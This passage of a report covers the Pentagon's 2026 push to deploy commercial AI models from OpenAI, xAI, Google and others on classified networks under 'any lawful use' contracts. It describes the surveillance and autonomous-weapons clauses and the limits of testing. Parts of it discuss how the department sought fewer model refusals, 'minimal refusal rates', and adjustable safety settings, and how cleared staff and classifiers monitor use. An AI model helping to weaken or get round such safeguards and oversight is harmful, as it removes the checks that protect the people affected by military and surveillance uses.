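Anthropic's usage policy bound customers who contracted for Claude through its partners, but OpenAI's policy does not seem to have bound those who contracted for GPT through Microsoft. According to The Intercept, Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, while OpenAI's own terms still prohibited military work. OpenAI removed that prohibition only in January 2024. The earlier sales would have made little sense if OpenAI's terms had bound Microsoft's customers. Those customers had contracts with Microsoft, so Microsoft's terms most likely governed what they could do.

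OpenAI could not have checked compliance, because Microsoft promised that prompts and answers in the Top Secret cloud would stay inside it and would not be available to OpenAI. The model would still have kept any refusal behavior OpenAI had trained into it.

Google sells Gemini on its own cloud and publishes its standard terms. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, in the version online in 2026, apply the company's general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. They cover government customers, and a reseller takes on the customer's obligations. If a service lets the customer disable its safety filters, the customer is solely responsible for the output. The department may have negotiated different terms, but its contract for the classified service is not public.

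Under the same terms, Google supplies its main generative models only as part of a cloud that it operates itself, and customers may not download any part of them. This gives Google more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude, because Google's cleared staff would run the servers. The terms do not establish whether those staff could read a classified prompt.

OpenAI's direct agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026 set rules for using its models on classified networks, but those rules may not cover the OpenAI models Microsoft sells. In a 2 March update, OpenAI said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The update did not mention Microsoft's sales, though Microsoft had been offering OpenAI's models to intelligence agencies at the Top Secret level since January 2025. An NSA analyst using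 GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's cloud would be using a Microsoft service under a Microsoft contract, so the exclusion might not apply.

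## The push to put every company's models on classified networks

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to give its staff the leading commercial models at every classification level, under contracts that allowed any lawful use. Reuters reported on the push on 11 February. xAI, OpenAI and Google signed classified agreements between February and April, and the department named five more companies on 1 May, but installing the models took longer than signing the agreements.

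### The memorandum of 9 January

Hegseth sent the six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, to the department's senior leaders and combatant commanders. It consists largely of orders with deadlines (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth made GenAI.mil one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and wanted it to give the department's three million people frontier models "at all classification levels". The portal handled only unclassified work, so the order meant either extending it to SIPRNet and JWICS or building something similar there. Another of the seven projects, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

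CDAO had to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and meeting that deadline also became a primary criterion for buying models. The deadline is hard to meet on a classified network, where technicians have to carry each new model across the air gap and officials have to test and approve it. A company could help by handing over its model before its public release. Otherwise CDAO would probably have to shorten the tests.

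Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. This would cover contracts with intermediaries such as Palantir, through which Anthropic's usage policy had reached the Pentagon. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's advice to contractors, warned that the new language would conflict with common acceptable-use policies and safety guardrails, and suggested that some companies might need a separate product for the military.

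The order on lawful use covers contracts but does not mention refusals trained into a model. Hegseth separately banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. Refusing to help plan an air strike is not necessarily untruthful, so a supplier could arguably satisfy both orders with a model that still refuses some lawful military requests.

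Hegseth also had Michael's office set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. The "blockers" he wanted to eliminate included authorizations to operate, as well as test and evaluation. The board could not abolish the operational test office, which Congress created by statute. But many rules governing military AI, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, are the department's own policies, and on a plain reading the board could waive them. The memorandum does not identify any rule that Hegseth wanted the board to waive.

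The most quoted line is Hegseth's judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", and two meanings would fit the passage, which is about measuring how fast the department adopts AI. In AI research, alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, so he may have been telling commanders to accept some risk of models misbehaving. In management language it can also mean agreement among offices, so he may have been telling them not to wait for every office to agree, including some that do the testing.

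CDAO was to rank AI projects by speed and impact, and future funding would depend mainly on measures of their use and their effect on missions. An office that spent three months looking for errors would rank low on speed. Hegseth did not order a separate measure of error rates, although the objectivity benchmarks might capture some mistakes.

### Hegseth's speech and the White House meeting

In his 12 January speech announcing Grok for GenAI.mil, Hegseth also promised to have "the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network" very soon, Lopez reported. Some later accounts merged the two statements into a plan to put Grok on classified networks. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a National Defense University essay, refers to integrating models "like Grok" across both kinds of network. Hegseth's statement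 about Grok concerned only the unclassified portal, but the broader reading was sensible, and xAI signed an agreement for classified use within six weeks.

He spoke days after Grok caused an international outcry by generating sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026).

On 10 February Michael met technology executives at the White House. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that he said the military aimed to make AI models available on both unclassified and classified networks. An anonymous official told Reuters that the Pentagon was "moving to deploy frontier AI capabilities across all classification levels". The Jerusalem Post's version of the Reuters story cites no other sources for what the department was now telling the companies.

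The Reuters story opens with the claim that the Pentagon wanted the models without many of the usual restrictions. Reuters wrote generally that Pentagon officials "have bristled" at restrictions and thought complying with American law should be enough, but it did not attribute this demand to Michael's remarks at the meeting. The unnamed sources are easy to believe because Hegseth had put both the networks and the contract terms in writing a month earlier. The main new information was that Michael had taken the demand to the executives in person.

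Reuters could not determine how or when the Pentagon planned to put chatbots on classified networks, and the companies did not say on the record. OpenAI said its new deal covered only GenAI.mil. Anthropic called its talks with the department "productive" sixteen days before they collapsed.

### Whether existing law is limit enough

A source told Axios in February that the "all lawful use" requirement hardly mattered for unclassified work because people would use the models to make PowerPoint slides, not autonomous weapons. The same requirement applies to far more serious decisions on classified networks, where staff plan operations and handle intelligence.

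The department argues first that forbidden uses are hard to define. A senior administration official told Axios that there was considerable grey area around Anthropic's two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The official said the Pentagon could not negotiate individual cases with a company or have Claude unexpectedly block some applications. Suppose an intelligence unit is following a foreign agent who has called 3,000 people, some of them American. The unit's lawyers already apply detailed rules about whose records it may open. If a contract also prohibits "mass surveillance", somebody has to decide whether opening 3,000 people's records counts, and the company and the lawyers may disagree.

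The best argument against relying on the law is the history of surveillance. Laperruque (2026) pointed out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision known as Section 215. Another provision, Section 702, lets it collect the communications of thousands of Americans, and potentially millions, without a warrant. The government considered both lawful, so a clause that permits anything lawful can permit much of what an ordinary person would call mass surveillance.

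The government's interpretation of the law can also be secret. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant for electronic location tracking. Agencies still buy location data from commercial brokers, and Laperruque wrote that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking this is constitutional. No independent court has ruled on the practice. He also recalled the Justice Department memos, written after 11 September 2001, that approved dragnet surveillance and torture. Officials treated the memos as law for years before the department withdrew them as unsound. Under a lawful-use clause, a similar opinion could determine what a model may do, and the company and the public might not see it.

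The department's strongest reply is that these are arguments for better laws and courts. Voters did not choose the staff who write an AI company's usage policy, and the company can change that policy whenever it likes. Laperruque partly agrees, since he thinks public debate should settle such questions, not opaque contracts between powerful technology companies and the government. The department is more convincing on who should decide these questions than on whether anyone has decided them. In late April Axios reported that Congress was "far from" passing rules for military AI, so for now a contract may be the only new limit available.

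Former officials raised a related objection in October, when they asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling against Anthropic. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the 17 signatories included former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They wrote that the department had not explained why it should have a capability for mass domestic surveillance or how it could use one lawfully. They also wrote that it had not reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with the US commitment to follow international law in military AI. The department could answer that it has no plan for mass surveillance and objects only to a supplier's definition of it. In that case, a narrow and clearly worded prohibition should barely restrict it.

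Rules on autonomous weapons have a similar problem of definition, even if Congress writes them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" to guarantee human control, arguing that without at least a few seconds to think, the person approving an attack becomes a rubber stamp. Five seconds seems a very low minimum. Laperruque cited Lavender, an Israeli system whose operators spent less than a minute reviewing each target it generated and thought they added nothing except "a stamp of approval". A thirty-second review would satisfy the proposed rule.

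### Errors in planning and targeting

AI researchers told Reuters that mistakes in classified settings could be deadly, and usage policies do little to prevent them. Suppose planners ask a model to condense 300 intelligence reports on a warehouse into one page, and the model leaves out a recent report that families have moved into the upper floor. The page reads well, so the commander approves a strike, and the lawyer who reviews the plan has read the same page. Neither Anthropic's two prohibitions nor a lawful-use clause would have prevented the strike, because a human made the decision and nobody meant to break the law.

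Annett and Giordano argue that as AI filters and ranks the information that reaches commanders, they base their judgement on what the model prioritizes instead of the unfiltered data. They recommend that military doctrine specify where AI may inform or speed up a decision, and that commanders remain responsible for decisions it influences. They support adopting AI but warn that competition with other countries can reduce tolerance for deep evaluation and debate.

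The department can fairly reply that an exhausted analyst with 300 reports will miss some too, and that slow planning also gets people killed. If the model misses fewer than the analyst, refusing to use it leads to more deaths. This is a good argument, but it depends on a comparison of error rates, and the department has not published one for these models.

Detecting rare errors also requires large tests. If a model omits a decisive report once in every 1,000 summaries, a test of 100 summaries has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. A headquarters that produces 200 summaries a day would get one with this error about every five days. Testers would need to check roughly 3,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. At twenty minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work, or one week for 25 people.

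Careful testing of one task can fit within Hegseth's 30 days if the department has enough testers, but it halved its operational test office in 2025. Hegseth wanted to learn from use instead, by putting tools in operators' hands and collecting feedback "within days not years". Feedback works well for software code, where a programmer soon sees that a program has failed, but less well for a target summary, because the people who relied on it may not find out that it left out a report until much later, if ever.

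### The case for several suppliers

Michael's argument for multiple suppliers is the least controversial part of the push. He told CNBC on 1 May that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. A single supplier can fall behind its competitors, suffer an outage or quarrel with its customer. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, called the expansion "long overdue". She thought comparing several models' answers would help users learn more quickly that the models differ in accuracy and speed.

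Comparing models' answers is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake. Switching models also carries risks. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to machines, told Scientific American that she worried about it early in the transition from Claude. Staff who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check, but they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Those with the most customised workflows were most at risk.

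The need for several suppliers also does not explain why all of them must accept the same terms, since the department could buy five models under five sets of rules. Its best answer is that a planner who switches models halfway through a task should not have to check which company forbids what. Hegseth's memorandum also requires systems built so that one component can replace another quickly, and differing rules would make that harder. But uniform terms could include a few prohibitions as easily as none. The terms were also not uniform by the end of April, since OpenAI had negotiated more control over its safety software than Google had.

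### OpenAI's agreement

On 23 February a source told Axios that the Pentagon had contacted OpenAI with "a new sense of urgency" but that the two sides were "not close". They signed a deal four days later, on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it that night. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), he said the deal was consistent with OpenAI's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on "human responsibility for the use of force". Requiring human responsibility is a looser standard than requiring a human decision, because an officer can be responsible for a weapon that chose its own target.

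OpenAI published part of the contract the next day. The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but the models may not direct an autonomous weapon on their own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban the weapons. If department policy permits a weapon to attack without a human decision, the clause does not forbid an OpenAI model from directing it.

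OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published wording supports this most clearly for the directive, which it cites by date (25 January 2023). The rest of that paragraph refers simply to "applicable law" and "Department policy". The unpublished parts of the contract may have firmer language.

The technical limits probably matter more. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud. The company says this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but one with a working link could in principle receive its targets from a model in a data centre. OpenAI would then rely on its cleared staff and its safety stack, which includes classifiers (programs that label requests by type), to detect this use.

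OpenAI also kept "full discretion" over the safety stack, which is surprising given what the department had objected to in Anthropic. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, a company's software has stopped a military user, which is what the official who complained to Axios about Claude had feared. Perhaps the department expected OpenAI to adjust the filters whenever they caused problems, or objected less to software controls than to a written prohibition. The draft clause on "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected, suggests that officials would have preferred fewer blocks.

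### The March additions

The first version of the surveillance clause covered only Americans' "private information". Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* pointed out that this could have excluded location, web-browsing and financial data bought from brokers. After widespread criticism, Altman asked Michael to rework the contract and told employees that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

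The language OpenAI published on 2 March prohibits intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans with commercially acquired data. An analyst who asks a model which phones appeared at three protest sites in an American city, and where their owners live, would break this rule on any ordinary reading.

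Laperruque doubts the government would read it that way. The government has argued for years that "surveillance" means only collecting data, so searching records it already holds does not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" might cover those searches, but the laws cited in the contract do not generally define them. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap. US Special Operations Command once bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculated that if 1% of them were American, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans without setting out to track any of them.

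Laperruque called the exclusion of intelligence agencies such as the NSA a meaningful restriction but asked whether an NSA analyst could get another office to run the search. OpenAI's published wording does not answer that question.

When Axios reported the additions, the two sides had agreed on them but not formally signed them. In September an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's prohibitions, including the one on mass domestic surveillance, were "reflected in our signed agreement", but did not explicitly say that the department had signed the March text.

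The same article describes the amendment of 27 February, under which OpenAI engineers help government employees install and use the system and can work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. OpenAI had presented its cleared staff mainly as a safeguard. An engineer posted to a headquarters could notice a forbidden use, but is also there to make the system useful to that headquarters, and would find it awkward to report close colleagues. OpenAI also promised to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop", and they might be better placed to object. The government redacted the whole section on "System Oversight", so outsiders cannot tell what powers either group has.

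OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. OpenAI does appear to have better means of detecting misuse, since Anthropic could not see what happened to Claude after delivery. But Anthropic's prohibitions applied even to lawful uses, whereas much of OpenAI's wording refers to existing law. Laperruque asked why the department had accepted from OpenAI the limits it had just rejected from Anthropic, and this difference may be the reason. A Pentagon official told Axios that the March additions showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

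### xAI and Google

xAI signed before OpenAI did. On 23 February a defence official confirmed that the company had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems under the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). It was unclear then whether Grok could fully replace Claude or how long that would take. xAI did not publish its contract language as OpenAI had, so even less is known about its terms.

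Google took two months longer, amending its existing Pentagon contract on 27 April to extend Gemini to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The full contract is classified, so the terms come from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that the government should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The source also said Google had no veto over how the government uses the models.

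If the phrase about oversight applies only to weapons, the agreement rejects mass surveillance of Americans altogether, but if it also applies to surveillance, mass surveillance with oversight would be acceptable. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI had kept control of its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

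More than 560 Google employees had urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse this kind of deal in an open letter on the day of the amendment, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. In 2018, an employee revolt led Google to abandon its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. This time the company said it was "proud" to belong to a broad group of firms supporting national security, in a statement quoted by Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

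Google seems to have kept some limits on what it will build itself. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. But under the reported terms, Google could not stop a military programmer with access to Gemini from asking for help with similar software.

The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the documents it had received on xAI and Google. This is weak evidence about their classified agreements, because the government had not yet released the equivalent paperwork for either company.

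### From eight agreements to working models

On 1 May the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Breaking Defense reported that it added Oracle a few hours later. SpaceX was on the list because it now included xAI. Michael told CNBC that the department had wanted makers of both proprietary and open-source models, as well as infrastructure companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds, and NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection presumably represented the open-source part, so the agreements did not mean eight new chatbots on classified networks.

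It also did not mean the models were ready to use. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, had said in March it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use for operations in Iran. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on 8 June. That was more than three months after the first signatures.

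ChatGPT and Grok were both in use on Maven by 10 September, judging by Michael's remarks to reporters, which Vincent covered. Michael said they had moved there "months ago". If testing was still under way in early June, the main switch probably came in June or July, four or five months after xAI and OpenAI signed.

| Company | Classified agreement | What it supplies | Latest public evidence of its own models in classified military use |
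|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Confirmed 23 February | Grok | In use on Maven by September |
| OpenAI | Signed 27 February, with wording added in March | Versions of ChatGPT | In use on Maven by September |
| Google | Amended 27 April | Gemini | In testing in June; no named user |
| Microsoft and Amazon Web Services | Announced 1 May | Cloud services | None, though both had already supported other companies' models |
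| NVIDIA and Reflection | Announced 1 May | Probably open models, and chips from NVIDIA | None |
| Oracle | Announced 1 May, hours after the others | Cloud services | None |

Gemini is the most surprising gap, because it was the first model on GenAI.mil and Google had offered it in a classified cloud since 2025. But when Michael praised the new models in September, he mentioned Gemini only as an example of a model that might have fallen behind. Staff may be using it on classified networks without anyone having said so, or Google may still have been short of servers there.

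Senators had asked for more information by then. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), dated 2 July, objected to the missing safeguards against misuse and to the lack of information for Congress and the public about how the department uses the tools.

The goal of putting GenAI.mil itself on every network also appears unmet. According to Vincent, the department cited only IL5 clearance for ChatGPT and Grok when they joined the portal on 31 August. The classified use that Michael described came through Palantir's Maven, as Claude's had.
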